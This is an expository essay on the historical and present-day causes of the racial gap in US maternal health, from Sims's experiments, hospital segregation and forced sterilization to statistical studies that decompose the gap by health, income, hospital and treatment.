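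Sims operated on about a dozen women, but his writings name only three. *Honoring the enslaved African American foremothers of modern women's health* describes Lucy as 17, Betsey as 18 and recently married, and Anarcha as 19 and mourning a stillbirth. Sims wrote to plantation owners in the summer of 1845 to ask for cases. He offered to house the women while he experimented on them if the owners paid for their clothes and taxes. Slaveholders had a financial interest in a cure because they profited from enslaved women's labor and childbearing.

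Sims operated on Anarcha 30 times without anesthesia, according to *The Legacy of James Marion Sims*. He finally closed her fistula with silver wire in 1849. He published the method in 1852 and later founded a women's hospital in New York, where many of his early patients were poor Irish immigrants.

Other surgeons developed operations on enslaved women. In *Medical Bondage* (2017), the historian Deirdre Cooper Owens describes François Marie Prevost, who performed some of the country's first cesarean sections on enslaved women in Louisiana. She argues that such doctors held incompatible beliefs. They assumed that Black and White women's bodies were similar enough for an operation tested on one group to work on the other, yet they wrote that Black women were unusually strong and felt less pain. Cooper Owens also describes the skill of Sims's enslaved patients, whom he trained to assist him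 in surgery and nurse one another.

Historians and doctors disagree about how to judge Sims. Durrenda Ojanuga argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 1993 that his experiments were unethical because enslaved women were in no position to refuse. L. Lewis Wall, a surgeon who had long treated fistulas, defended Sims in the same journal in 2006. Wall argued that fistulas caused enough misery for the women to want surgery despite the pain, and that Sims wrote at the time that they did want it.

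They also disagree about the lack of anesthesia. Surgeons first demonstrated ether publicly in October 1846, after Sims's experiments had begun, and many were slow to adopt it. In an 1857 lecture, Sims said he never used anesthesia for fistula operations because they were not painful enough to justify the risk. Some critics maintain he did give it to White patients, which would make the omission harder to excuse.

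Wall's defense gives a good reason why a woman with a fistula might have agreed to an operation, but it does not show that she could have refused. The women left no accounts of their own, so everything known about their wishes comes from the surgeon, who operated on them with their owners' permission.

These operations may still affect care today through clinicians' beliefs about pain and Black women's trust in medicine. Doctors went on teaching that Black people tolerate pain better, and some clinicians still hold false beliefs of this kind. *Listen to the Whispers before They Become Screams*, a review of Black maternal health, argues that historical abuses also affect whether women seek care and how much confidence they have in it. This account is reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect. Beliefs about pain had many sources besides Sims, including slaveholders who never practiced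 medicine, so his contribution is impossible to isolate.

### The displacement of Black midwives

In 1900 midwives attended about half of all births in the United States. In the South most midwives were Black women who had learned from older midwives, and they delivered poor White babies as well as Black ones.

From the 1910s, many doctors and health officials blamed midwives for the country's high death rates, often in openly racist terms. States began to require midwives to register, attend classes and submit to inspections. The Sheppard-Towner Act of 1921 gave states federal money for the health of mothers and infants, and southern states spent some of it on nurses who trained and supervised midwives and inspected their bags and homes. Officials withdrew permits from women they considered too old, unclean or uncooperative. The federal funding ended in 1929, but the state rules remained.

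There is good evidence that some of these measures saved lives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared places that introduced midwife licensing at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that licensing reduced maternal mortality by roughly 7%. *Saving Babies* (Moehling and Thomasson, 2014) found that home visits by nurses and health clinics under the Sheppard-Towner Act reduced infant deaths, especially among infants who were not White.

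More seriously, officials restricted midwives in places where Black women had little access to hospitals. Almond, Chay and Greenstone (2006), in *Civil Rights, the War on Poverty, and Black-White Convergence in Infant Mortality*, examined birth records from 1955 to 1965. In the rural South, 40% of Black babies were born without a hospital and a doctor, compared with 4% of White babies. In Mississippi, the figures were more than half and 2%.

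As hospitals opened to Black women and Medicaid began to pay for their care, states stopped licensing these midwives, as Alabama did in 1976. Black families lost attendants who knew them well, and few Black women could enter the professions that took over the work. Births were now recorded in hospital charts, usually written by staff from outside the woman's community. Nobody has estimated how much the loss of these midwives contributes to maternal deaths today.

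### Segregated hospitals

The federal government helped pay for segregated hospitals through the Hill-Burton Act of 1946, which funded hospital construction and allowed "separate but equal" facilities. Within twenty years the program had built 350,000 beds, about half the hospital beds in the country. Almond and colleagues report that officials approved 89 projects for facilities that would admit only one race, and that 90% of the money for those projects went to hospitals for White patients.

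In a 1963 survey, 85% of southern hospitals reported some form of racial segregation or exclusion, compared with fewer than 2% in the North and West. Many put Black patients in a separate wing or on a separate floor. Senator Jacob Javits of New York told the Senate in 1962 that hospitals often turned Black patients away when the Black wards were full, even if other beds were empty. In the mostly Black counties of Mississippi, White patients had more than five times as many beds per birth as Black patients.

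Hospital segregation ended through a court case, a law and a threat to withhold money. George Simkins, a Black dentist in Greensboro, North Carolina, joined other doctors and patients in suing two private hospitals that had taken Hill-Burton money and excluded Black people. In November 1963 a federal appeals court ruled that the Hill-Burton Act's "separate but equal" provision was unconstitutional. The judges wrote that discrimination in hospitals was partly responsible for North Carolina's high rate of Black infant deaths.

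Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by any institution that received federal funds. Many southern hospitals ignored it until 1966, when the Johnson administration made compliance a condition of payment under Medicare, the new insurance program for older people. Federal inspectors checked whether hospitals assigned patients to rooms without regard to race.

In April 1966, officials estimated that only a quarter of southern hospitals complied with federal desegregation rules, according to *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2020). By the end of June, hospitals with 92% of the nation's beds had complied. However, 214 southern hospitals gave up federal money to stay segregated.

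### Whether desegregation saved infants

Between 1965 and 1975 the Black infant mortality rate fell from 40 to 24 deaths per 1,000 births, and the gap between Black and White infants narrowed substantially for the only time since World War II. Almond and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to desegregation. They focused on deaths between 28 days and one year of age because hospitals in the 1960s could treat the main causes of those deaths, pneumonia and severe diarrhea, but could do little for very premature babies.

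Mississippi provided a natural experiment because many of its hospitals delayed desegregation. Almond and colleagues compared death rates in each hospital's county before and after the hospital met the federal requirements. They found that deaths among Black infants fell sharply once a local hospital qualified, especially deaths from treatable causes, and that White infants did not share the improvement. The proportion of Black births that took place in hospitals also rose immediately. They estimated that desegregation saved 5,000 to 7,000 Black infants by 1975.

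Anderson, Charles and Rees repeated the test with 403 counties in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina, and came to the opposite conclusion. Their basic model was:

infant deaths per 1,000 births = county effect + year effect + α × access

Access is 1 if the county had a hospital that qualified for Medicare and 0 if it did not. For a county without a hospital, access depends on neighboring counties instead. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and α is the estimated effect of access.

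The dispute is about the year effect. Black infant deaths were already falling across the region before 1966. If deaths fall everywhere by two per 1,000 each year, a county whose hospital qualifies in 1967 will have fewer deaths afterwards even if the hospital changes nothing. The year effect removes changes that all counties share, so α depends on differences between counties with and without access in the same year.

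When Anderson and colleagues left out the year effect, they found a large benefit, as Almond and colleagues had. Black infant deaths were lower by 3.2 per 1,000 in the first year of access and by 13.3 per 1,000 after four or more years. But the decline had begun before the hospitals qualified, and the pattern for White infants was essentially the same, although White families already had access to these hospitals.

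The benefit disappeared with the year effect and controls for county characteristics. The estimated effect of access, α, was an increase of 1.6 deaths per 1,000, which was not statistically significant. At the favorable end of the 90% confidence interval, access prevented 0.4 deaths per 1,000. The Black infant mortality rate in the five states fell by 14.4 per 1,000 between 1965 and 1973, so even that effect would account for less than 3% of the decline. Almond and colleagues had noted that their own result lost statistical significance when they included year effects, which they attributed to the small variation in dates within Mississippi.

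The later study makes the stricter comparison, but its estimate depends heavily on 68 of the 403 counties, because the other 335 already had access in 1967, the first year the study counts as treated. If Black families in those 68 counties were already traveling to integrated hospitals nearby, or if local hospitals had begun to admit them before qualifying, the study would underestimate the benefit.

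Medicare approval was also a poor guide to how hospitals behaved. A public health official told Congress in 1973 that some Mississippi hospitals moved beds around before an inspection to appear integrated. Anderson and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that the campaign's changes were mostly cosmetic. If they are right, the study provides little evidence about what full integration would have achieved.

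The timing and causes of the deaths still suggest that desegregation had some effect. In Mississippi, Black infant deaths from pneumonia and diarrhea fell sharply starting in 1966, while the number among White infants stayed nearly constant. But other changes came at about the same time, including rising Black incomes, falling birth rates and new community health centers. The size of the effect is still unsettled. The estimate of 5,000 to 7,000 lives saved depends on a trend whose effect cannot be separated from that of desegregation using the Mississippi data alone.

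Evidence from another hospital program suggests that better facilities can reduce racial gaps. Naked Capitalism's *Investments in Hospital Infrastructure Reduced Mortality in the US South* (2024), a reprinted column by economists, describes a large twentieth-century modernization program that narrowed the gap in infant mortality between Black and White families by a quarter. That program improved hospitals, whereas the Medicare campaign changed their admission rules.

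All of these studies measured infant deaths, so they are only indirect evidence about mothers. From 1965 to 1975, the maternal mortality rate fell from 88.3 to 31.3 among Black women and from 21.0 to 9.1 among White women, which reduced the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate from 4.2 to 3.4. Desegregation may have contributed, but Medicaid, contraception and legal abortion also became more widely available in that decade.

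Formal integration did not spread patients evenly among hospitals. Federal auditors reported in 1972 that a single public hospital in Atlanta treated 58% of the city's Black hospital patients during one week, and one in Birmingham treated 49%. Five private hospitals in the two cities together admitted 442 White patients and 12 Black patients. Private hospitals routinely refused to let Black doctors treat patients there, which kept out many of those doctors' patients too. This separation of patients by hospital is the most direct link between segregation and the present, because the hospital where a woman gives birth determines her care and which staff write her record.

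### Sterilization without consent

In June 1973, doctors in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilized two Black sisters, Minnie Lee Relf, aged 14, and Mary Alice Relf, aged 12, through a federally funded family planning program. Their mother, who could not read, had marked a consent form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. The family sued, and in 1974 a federal judge found that federal programs had been paying for the sterilization of 100,000 to 150,000 poor people a year, and that officials had pressured some of them by threatening to stop their welfare benefits.

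States had run their own sterilization programs for decades. North Carolina sterilized about 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974, most of them with the approval of a state Eugenics Board. The early victims were mostly White, but by the 1960s Black women were the majority. In 1968 the state sterilized Elaine Riddick, a Black 14-year-old, when she gave birth to a child conceived through rape. The board's file described her as "feebleminded". In such cases the operation depended on a written judgment about the patient that she had little chance to see or correct.

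The Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to Native Americans, also sterilized women without proper consent. In 1976 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined four of the service's twelve regions. It counted 3,406 sterilizations between 1973 and 1976, including 36 of women under 21, despite a moratorium on sterilizing women that young. Many consent forms did not meet federal requirements.

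The auditors worked from records and did not interview the women, so they could show that the paperwork was inadequate but not how many women had agreed freely. Activists have estimated that doctors sterilized a quarter or more of Native women of childbearing age in this period. The audit covered only some regions and years, so it can neither confirm nor rule out a figure that high.

These sterilizations had lasting effects on families' trust in doctors and on the rules for consent. They could not raise the women's own risk in later pregnancies, because the women had no later pregnancies. Federal regulations now require a woman on Medicaid to sign a consent form at least 30 days before a sterilization, with exceptions for premature birth and emergency surgery. The rule protects women from being pressured to consent during labor. It can also prevent a woman who wants the operation from having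 it after she gives birth, if she signed too late or the hospital cannot find the form.

The most direct research on how medical abuse affects trust concerns the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated from 1932 to 1972. Alsan and Wanamaker (2018), cited by Anderson and colleagues, found that living closer to Tuskegee had lasting effects on whether Black people trusted doctors' judgment. This makes it more plausible that forced sterilization had a similar effect in the communities where it was common. But the Tuskegee study involved men, and no comparable study has linked distrust over forced sterilization to missed prenatal visits or maternal deaths.

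### Redlining

In the late 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, drew maps that graded neighborhoods in more than 200 cities by the risk of lending there. The grades ran from A ("best") to D ("hazardous"), and the maps showed D areas in red. The agency's appraisers treated having Black residents as a reason to give a neighborhood a low grade. The term "redlining" now refers more broadly to denying such neighborhoods mortgages and other services.

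Redlining may affect maternal health through wealth and place. Families who could not get mortgages built up less property to pass on, and their neighborhoods attracted less investment. *Listen to the Whispers* connects redlining with poorer access to transport, supermarkets and health care. Patient records contain addresses, so a model that uses an address, or a neighborhood score calculated from it, can pick up racial segregation even if developers remove race from the data.

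Several studies have compared the old maps with recent births. Hollenbach, Thornburg and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Historically Redlined Districts and Racial Disparities in Current Obstetric Outcomes*, analyzed 64,804 births in 17 zip codes. Women in historically redlined zip codes had a higher risk of preterm birth and of periviable birth (birth so early that the baby may not survive even with intensive care).

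This association does not show that the maps caused the early births. Appraisers gave low grades to neighborhoods that were already poor, with older housing and more Black residents. Those conditions could have harmed later generations even without the maps. Seventeen zip codes are also a small sample, however many births they contain, because women in the same zip code share many of the same conditions.

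Nardone, Casey and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between historical redlining and birth outcomes*, tried to deal with this problem by matching California neighborhoods that had been similar in the 1940 census but had received different grades. They then compared births from 2006 to 2015. Areas graded C had slightly more preterm births than matched areas graded B, which fits the redlining explanation. But areas graded D had slightly fewer than matched areas graded C. If a worse grade had caused lasting harm by itself, areas graded D should have had the worst outcomes.

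Gentrification may explain the unexpected result, since wealthier residents have moved into some formerly redlined districts. Gao, Morello-Frosch and colleagues therefore considered both the old redlining grades and recent gentrification when they studied life-threatening complications in *Historical Redlining, Contemporary Gentrification, and Severe Maternal Morbidity in California, 2005-2018* (2024). Changes in who lives in these districts complicate this research generally, because a new mother in a formerly redlined district may have no family connection to the people lenders once refused.

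Historians also question how much the maps influenced lending. Price Fishback and other economic historians have found that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation made most of its loans before it finished the maps, and that many went to neighborhoods it later colored red. They place more of the blame on the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages and largely avoided Black neighborhoods from the start. If they are right, the red areas roughly show where discrimination and poverty were concentrated in the 1930s, and studies that use them cannot isolate the effect of a lending decision.

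## What explains the gap today: health, income, hospitals and treatment

In most research on today's gap, researchers use statistical models to estimate how much of it would remain if Black and White women were alike in one respect, such as their health, their income or the hospital where they give birth. They usually report the share of the gap that a factor "explains". A factor explains part of the gap in this sense if it differs between the groups and is associated with worse outcomes, whether or not it causes them.

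### Health before pregnancy

Black women are more likely than White women to enter pregnancy with a chronic illness. In a national survey of women who gave birth between 2023 and 2025, 14% of Black mothers and 7% of White mothers reported having high blood pressure in the three months before pregnancy, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families' *Listening to Black Mothers* (2026).

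Yuan, Atanasov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring maternal mortality and mortality disparities*, estimated how much such differences contribute to maternal deaths. They had no medical records for the women, so as a rough measure of each group's health they used the rate at which women of the same race and age died of natural causes other than pregnancy. They covered women aged 15 to 44 from 2010 to 2022 and left out deaths from COVID-19.

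They first fitted a model to White women only:

maternal deaths = a + b₁ × other natural deaths + b₂ × non-natural deaths + b₃ × births

Each quantity is a rate for one age group in one state and year. Non-natural deaths are those from causes such as accidents and violence. The values of a and the three b's are those that best fit the deaths of White women.

Yuan and colleagues then put Black women's death and birth rates into the formula. The predicted rate, 20.4 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, is the rate Black women would have if poor health raised their risk only as much as it does for White women. Their actual rate was 37.3, or 1.83 times the predicted rate. The table gives the same calculation for the other groups.

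| Group | Actual rate | Rate predicted from health | Actual rate ÷ White rate | Actual rate ÷ predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.8 | 13.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Black | 37.3 | 20.4 | 2.70 | 1.83 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 35.7 | 28.6 | 2.58 | 1.25 |
| Hispanic | 12.1 | 9.5 | 0.88 | 1.27 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 12.6 | 9.6 | 0.91 | 1.31 |

Health seems to account for most of the gap between American Indian or Alaska Native women and White women. The remaining ratio of 1.25 is not statistically different from 1, although with only 152 deaths the study could easily have missed a real difference. Hispanic and Asian women die of other natural causes much less often than White women, so the model predicts fewer maternal deaths among them too. But their maternal deaths are about as common as White women's, which suggests that their good general health hides an extra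 risk in pregnancy or maternity care.

For Black women, the share of the gap that health explains depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio, and both measures are correct. The rate predicted from their health is 6.6 deaths per 100,000 above the White rate, and the actual rate is 23.5 above it, so health explains 28% of the difference. Accounting for health lowers the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate from 2.70 to 1.83, which removes about half of its excess over 1.

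The true margin of error for the 1.83 estimate is also probably wider than the published range of 1.75 to 1.91. The standard error of b₁ is 35% to 49% of b₁ itself, depending on the age group, so the part of the predicted rate that depends on b₁ must be uncertain by a similar proportion.

It is also unclear what the health measure captures. Deaths from other natural causes had a correlation of 0.85 with maternal deaths from direct complications, such as hemorrhage, and 0.60 with those from existing illnesses. If the measure reflected only chronic illness, the second correlation would more likely be the higher one. The measure may also reflect poverty or poor medical care.

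Studies of severe maternal morbidity (SMM) can use each woman's diagnoses, but they disagree even more about the role of health. *The Increasing Contribution of Comorbidities* (Jones, Peek and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.7 million deliveries nationwide and found that differences in existing illnesses and pregnancy conditions accounted for 30.6% of the gap between Black and White women in 2013 and 35.7% in 2022. *Racial Disparities in Maternal Health* (Milazzo, 2024) attributed up to 78% of the gap in Texas to health conditions before delivery.

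In Georgia, medical conditions explained only 5.6% of the gap, according to *Examination of the Black-White racial disparity in severe maternal morbidity* (2024). The study's model included only a few conditions, mainly diabetes and high blood pressure. It also adjusted for insurance, marital status and hospital. Because these factors overlap with health, they account for some of the gap that another model would attribute to medical conditions.

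Health before pregnancy also cannot fully explain the gap, because several of the deadliest conditions begin in pregnancy or labor. *A Review of Racial Disparities in Infant Mortality in the US* reports that four causes account for 59% of the gap in maternal deaths between Black and White women: preeclampsia and eclampsia, hemorrhage, embolism (a blocked blood vessel) and postpartum cardiomyopathy (a form of heart failure). Survival depends partly on how quickly staff recognize and treat these conditions. *Racial Disparities in U.S. Peripartum Cardiomyopathy*, which pooled earlier studies, found that Black patients died of the heart condition at four times the rate of White patients. Differences in age, diabetes and insurance probably explain only part of that disparity.

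### When adjustment removes the effect of racism

Suppose discrimination raises a woman's blood pressure, and the high pressure later kills her in childbirth. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a step between a cause and its outcome. A statistical model that compares Black and White women with the same blood pressure leaves out the deaths that discrimination caused in this way.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that differences in general health may reflect past or present racism. Their ratio of 1.83 is a reasonable estimate of how much more dangerous pregnancy is for Black women than their general health would predict. It does not capture the total effect of racism on maternal deaths well, because some of the deaths attributed to general health in their model may also be due to racism.

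Adjustment can also distort the part of the gap that remains. If doctors miss high blood pressure more often in Black women than in white women, a larger share of Black women without a recorded diagnosis will have the disease. A model that relies on recorded diagnoses will not account for their illness, so it will leave their complications unexplained. The cause would then seem to be care during delivery, even though the diagnosis was missed at a prenatal visit.

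The estimated effect of neighborhood on maternal death can depend heavily on what researchers adjust for. *Racialized economic segregation and health outcomes* describes a study in which women in poor, mostly Black neighborhoods had a 73% higher risk of maternal death than women in rich, mostly White ones. When the researchers also adjusted for each woman's own race, the figure fell to 17%. Race and neighborhood overlap so closely in the United States that the data provide little basis for dividing their shared effect between them.

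### The weathering hypothesis

Arline Geronimus, a public health researcher, proposed in 1992 that Black women's health declines earlier in adulthood than White women's because of the accumulated strain of discrimination and economic hardship. She called this process weathering. Repeated stress keeps blood pressure, stress hormones and inflammation high, which gradually damages the heart and other organs. The hypothesis uses age as a rough measure of exposure to this strain, so it predicts that racial gaps in health will widen during the childbearing years.

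Geronimus started from a pattern in infant deaths. Among White women, babies of teenage mothers were more likely to die than babies of mothers in their twenties, but among Black women the reverse was true. In 2006 she and her colleagues tested the idea with allostatic load, a count of bodily measurements, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, that are in a high-risk range. Black adults had higher scores than White adults of the same age, and poverty did not account for the difference.

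Maternal deaths only partly fit the weathering prediction that the gap widens with age. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the maternal death rate for Black women was 2.0 times the White rate at ages 15 to 24, 3.3 times at 25 to 34 and 3.1 times at 35 to 44, so the gap widened at first but then stopped widening. For other natural causes of death, which weathering should also make more common, the ratio stayed close to 2 in all three groups. Both gaps grow steeply with age when measured in deaths per 100,000, but this is weaker evidence for weathering because most gaps measured this way grow when the underlying risk rises with age.

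Women who have babies at 40 also differ from those who have them at 20 in education, income and reasons for waiting, so comparing the age groups cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effects of stress.

A more direct test would measure stress in the body and follow women through pregnancy. In *An Increased Multidimensional Early Pregnancy Allostatic Load*, Heerboth, Jones and colleagues (2026) partly did this by scoring 493 women from 0 to 6 on blood pressure, weight and markers of inflammation early in pregnancy. Women with higher scores more often developed complications linked to the placenta, such as preeclampsia. But two of the six points came from blood pressure, and doctors diagnose preeclampsia partly from high blood pressure, so some association was almost inevitable. The study also did not test whether discrimination had raised the scores.

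Weathering plausibly explains why Black women enter pregnancy in worse health. The evidence that Black women have more signs of long-term strain is stronger than the evidence that this strain causes their higher rate of maternal death.

### Income and insurance

Richer mothers are less likely to die than poorer ones, but income does not close the racial gap. *Maternal and Infant Health Inequality* (Kennedy-Moulton, Miller and colleagues, 2022) linked families' tax returns to the records of about two million births to first-time mothers in California from 2007 to 2016. The researchers identified deaths by matching mothers to Social Security records, which avoids the errors of the pregnancy checkbox. They counted deaths from any cause within a year of the birth, so their rates are higher than the official ones.

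Among all mothers, those in the poorest 5% of families died at a rate of 4.4 per 10,000 births, compared with 1.3 in the richest 5%, even though the two groups had similar rates of severe complications. The complication rates were similar mainly because rich mothers were older and more often had twins.

In the study, Black mothers in the richest fifth of families died at a rate of 4.3 per 10,000 births, compared with 2.7 for White mothers in the poorest fifth. But so few women died that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.45). If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 45% of the time.

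The results for babies are much firmer. Premature birth affected 15.0% of Black babies in the richest 5% of families, compared with 9.1% of White babies in the poorest 5%. For most outcomes, including severe complications in mothers, the gap between Black and White families was about as wide among the richest as among the poorest.

Income over two years is an incomplete measure of a family's resources. Black families typically have much less wealth than White families with the same income, and a mother who earns a high salary at 35 may have grown up poor. So the study rules out current income as the main explanation, but not other economic causes.

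Military families help test whether insurance explains the gap, because Tricare, the military's health program, covers them regardless of income. *Severe Maternal Morbidity* (Iodice, Tindal and colleagues, 2024) used birth certificates for 6.3 million births from 2017 to 2019, including 123,206 that Tricare paid for. Across all types of insurance, 0.92% of Black mothers and 0.63% of White mothers had a severe complication. The paper reports the ratio as 1.36, but its counts give 1.46.

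Black women with Tricare still had a significantly higher risk than White women. The gap was slightly smaller than under other insurance, but that difference could be due to chance. Birth certificates record only a few kinds of severe complication, and the study did not adjust for the mothers' health. Women with Tricare also gave birth in different places, since it pays for care in both civilian and military hospitals.

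Evidence from Georgia also suggests that better insurance does not remove the gap. In *Decomposing Racial Disparities in Severe Maternal Morbidity Within Insurance Groups*, Adams, Markowitz and colleagues (2025) found that severe complications were more common among women on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, than among women with private insurance. But the gap between Black and White women was larger among the privately insured than among those on Medicaid.

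### The hospital

Black and White women often give birth in different hospitals, partly because of the segregation of neighborhoods and hospitals described earlier. *Site of Delivery Contribution to Black-White Severe Maternal Morbidity Disparity* (Howell, Egorova and colleagues, 2016) measured the consequences in New York City, using 353,773 deliveries in 40 hospitals from 2011 to 2013. Severe complications, including blood transfusions, occurred in 4.2% of deliveries to Black women and 1.5% of deliveries to White women.

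Howell and colleagues adjusted each hospital's rate of severe complications for its patients' age, education, insurance, weight and illnesses. The adjusted rates still ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 per 100 deliveries. The one-third of hospitals with the lowest rates handled 65% of White deliveries but only 23% of Black deliveries.

They then simulated what would happen if Black women delivered at the same hospitals as White women. For each Black mother, they used the model to calculate her risk of a severe complication at every hospital in the city. They averaged these risks, weighting each hospital by the share of White mothers who delivered there, and compared the average with her risk at the hospital she used. Adding up the differences gave 940 fewer severe complications among Black women, which would lower their rate from 4.2% to 2.9%.

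That drop of 1.3 percentage points is nearly half of the 2.7-point gap; the paper's exact figure is 47.7%. In one place the paper wrongly gives 47.7% as the fall in Black women's own rate, but that fall is about 31%. It also presents the 940 complications as an annual figure, although they cover three years of births.

The simulation assumes that women with the same recorded characteristics have the same underlying risk, whichever hospital they choose. If women at certain hospitals are sicker or poorer in ways the records do not capture, the simulation counts their added risk as an effect of the hospital. Howell and colleagues say this could exaggerate the hospital's role.

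A similar simulation in California attributed a far smaller share of the gap to hospitals. *Birth hospital and racial and ethnic differences in severe maternal morbidity* (Mujahid, Kan and colleagues, 2021) covered about three million births in 245 hospitals and found that the hospital accounted for 7.8% of the gap between Black and White women. Before adjustment, 53% of Black women and 33% of White women gave birth in the third of hospitals with the highest complication rates. After adjustment for patients' health and background, the figures were 38% and 33%, which suggests that much of the apparent difference between hospitals came from differences between their patients.

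Complication rates also varied less among California's hospitals than among New York City's, so changing hospitals would make less difference. Hispanic and Asian women in California would have had about 960 additional severe complications if they had used the same hospitals as White women. The paper's abstract obscures this by saying that the hospital "accounted for" 16% to 24% of the gaps between these groups and White women.

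The Georgia study of all deliveries falls between the two. Its model explained 30.4% of the gap at first and 49.8% after the researchers added a separate constant for each hospital. These constants, which capture lasting differences in quality that the other data miss, accounted for 15.1% of the gap. The researchers interpret this as a sign of unequal care within the same hospital, but a constant that applies to all of a hospital's patients is better evidence of differences between hospitals.

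In California, Black women had 25% higher odds of a severe complication than White women who gave birth in the same hospital, even after adjustment for health and background.

Hospitals also affect whether a woman survives a complication. *Failure to Rescue a Major Driver of Excess Maternal Mortality*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, describes a study of more than 73 million deliveries over 19 years. Deaths among women who had a severe complication, which the researchers call failure to rescue, accounted for more than half of the threefold gap in maternal deaths between Black and White women. Some of these women may have arrived sicker, but care after a complication is an obvious place to look for the cause.

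### Treatment during labor

Cesareans offer the clearest evidence that doctors treat similar Black and White women differently. The operation can save a life, but an unnecessary one exposes a woman to the risks of surgery and makes later pregnancies more dangerous. *Drivers of Racial Differences in C-Sections* (Corredor-Waldron, Currie and Schnell, 2024) examined nearly a million births in New Jersey from 2008 to 2017, focusing on unscheduled deliveries, in which the mother had not planned a cesarean.

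Among these women, 21.1% of Black mothers and 16.9% of White mothers had a cesarean, a relative gap of 24.8%. Black mothers had less medical need for the operation on average, mainly because they were younger. After the researchers adjusted for medical risk, education, insurance, hospital and the individual doctor, the gap was still 20.1%, which means the same doctors were operating more often on Black women than on White women with similar records.

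The records might still have missed some medical reason for the extra operations. Corredor-Waldron and colleagues tested this by looking at times when a scheduled cesarean was already under way in the hospital. Operating rooms and staff are then harder to get, so doctors should drop the least necessary operations first. If Black women had medical needs that the records missed, doctors would cut back more on operating on White women, and the racial gap would grow. If doctors were performing more unnecessary operations on Black women, the gap would shrink.

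Among women with the lowest medical risk, 8.0% of Black mothers and 4.8% of White mothers had a cesarean when no scheduled operation was in progress. When one was in progress, the rates fell to almost zero for Black mothers and 1.6% for White mothers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among high-risk women, the rate fell from 55.3% to 38.9% when a scheduled operation was in progress, and the effect was about the same for both races.

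This is strong evidence that hidden illness does not explain the extra cesareans, but it does not show why doctors perform them. They may, for instance, underestimate a Black woman's chance of a safe vaginal birth or find it easier to overrule her wishes. Corredor-Waldron told Scientific American that the data cannot show exactly what drives the decision. The racial gap was smaller among patients of Black doctors (14.9%) than of White doctors (22.3%), but the difference could be due to chance.

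The effect of these operations on mothers' health is less certain. The September 2024 version of the paper concluded that the extra cesareans harmed both mothers and infants, but its current abstract mentions harm only to infants. The results may also differ elsewhere, as a 2026 study by Mollard, Xiao and Bena of low-risk women having their first baby found no significant racial difference in adjusted cesarean rates.

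Black women also receive less pain relief during and after birth. Corredor-Waldron and colleagues cite studies in which Black mothers were less likely to have an epidural during labor and received opioids less often after birth, despite reporting more pain. Some of the difference in epidurals may reflect what women wanted, but preference is a less plausible explanation for the difference in opioids, given the pain the women reported.

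False beliefs about Black people's bodies may be one reason clinicians undertreat their pain. In 2016 the psychologist Kelly Hoffman and colleagues gave 222 White medical students and residents a list of statements about biological differences, including the false claim that Black people have thicker skin. About half endorsed at least one false statement. The participants also read two invented cases, one about a Black patient and one about a White patient. Those who held more false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain as lower than the White patient's and recommended less appropriate treatment.

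Participants who held few or no false beliefs did not underrate the Black patient's pain. This supports a link between the beliefs and the judgments, but other attitudes could explain both. The experiment used written cases instead of real patients, and neither case was about childbirth.

### Mistreatment and discrimination

In a 2023 CDC survey of about 2,400 mothers, 20% of all respondents and 30% of Black mothers reported mistreatment during maternity care, such as staff ignoring requests for help or shouting at them. The National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group, surveyed more than 1,600 Black mothers and listed disrespect, mistreatment and being ignored among their main concerns. Of those mothers, 23% could not get their first prenatal appointment as early as they wanted.

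Surveys capture events that a hospital chart may omit, but they depend on memory and on what each woman considers mistreatment. Women who had a bad experience may also be more willing to answer. The surveys are good evidence that Black mothers feel disrespected more often, but they cannot show on their own how often disrespect leads to a missed diagnosis or a death.

Maternal mortality review committees look for that connection in individual deaths. Since May 2020 they have been able to record whether discrimination contributed to a death. Their form defines discrimination as treating someone more or less favorably because of a group they belong to, which can show up in a patient's care or in how staff communicate with her. Among 602 deaths from 2017 to 2019, the committees answered "yes" for 14%, "probably" for 16%, "no" for 46% and "unknown" for 25%, according to CDC's *Circumstances Contributing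 to Pregnancy-Related Deaths*.

The combined 30% covers every kind of discrimination and women of all races, so it is not an estimate of deaths from racial discrimination. In CDC's example, staff dismissed the abdominal pain of a woman with a history of drug use, which delayed treatment of her ruptured ectopic pregnancy.

The committees were also much less sure about discrimination than about the other circumstances on the form. They answered "unknown" for only 4% of deaths when asked about obesity and 6% when asked about substance use disorder. Weight and drug use usually appear in a chart, but discrimination seldom does, so the committees may miss cases of it. They may also attribute an ordinary mistake to discrimination because they know the patient died.

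### Why the shares cannot be added

The table lists the main estimates of how much one factor explains of the gap in severe complications between Black and White women.

| Place and years | Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2016–2022 | Health conditions before delivery | up to 78% |
| United States, 2022 | Existing illnesses and pregnancy conditions | 36% |
| Georgia, 2016–2020 | Medical conditions | 6% |
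| New York City, 2011–2013 | Hospital | 48% |
| Georgia, 2016–2020 | Lasting differences between hospitals | 15% |
| California, 2007–2012 | Hospital | 8% |

The Texas figure for health and the New York figure for hospitals cannot be added together (they would total 126% of the gap) because the two studies cover different women and measure overlapping factors. For example, a woman with untreated high blood pressure may live in a poor neighborhood and give birth at a struggling public hospital. Her complication would be counted under health in a study of illness and under the hospital in a study of hospitals.

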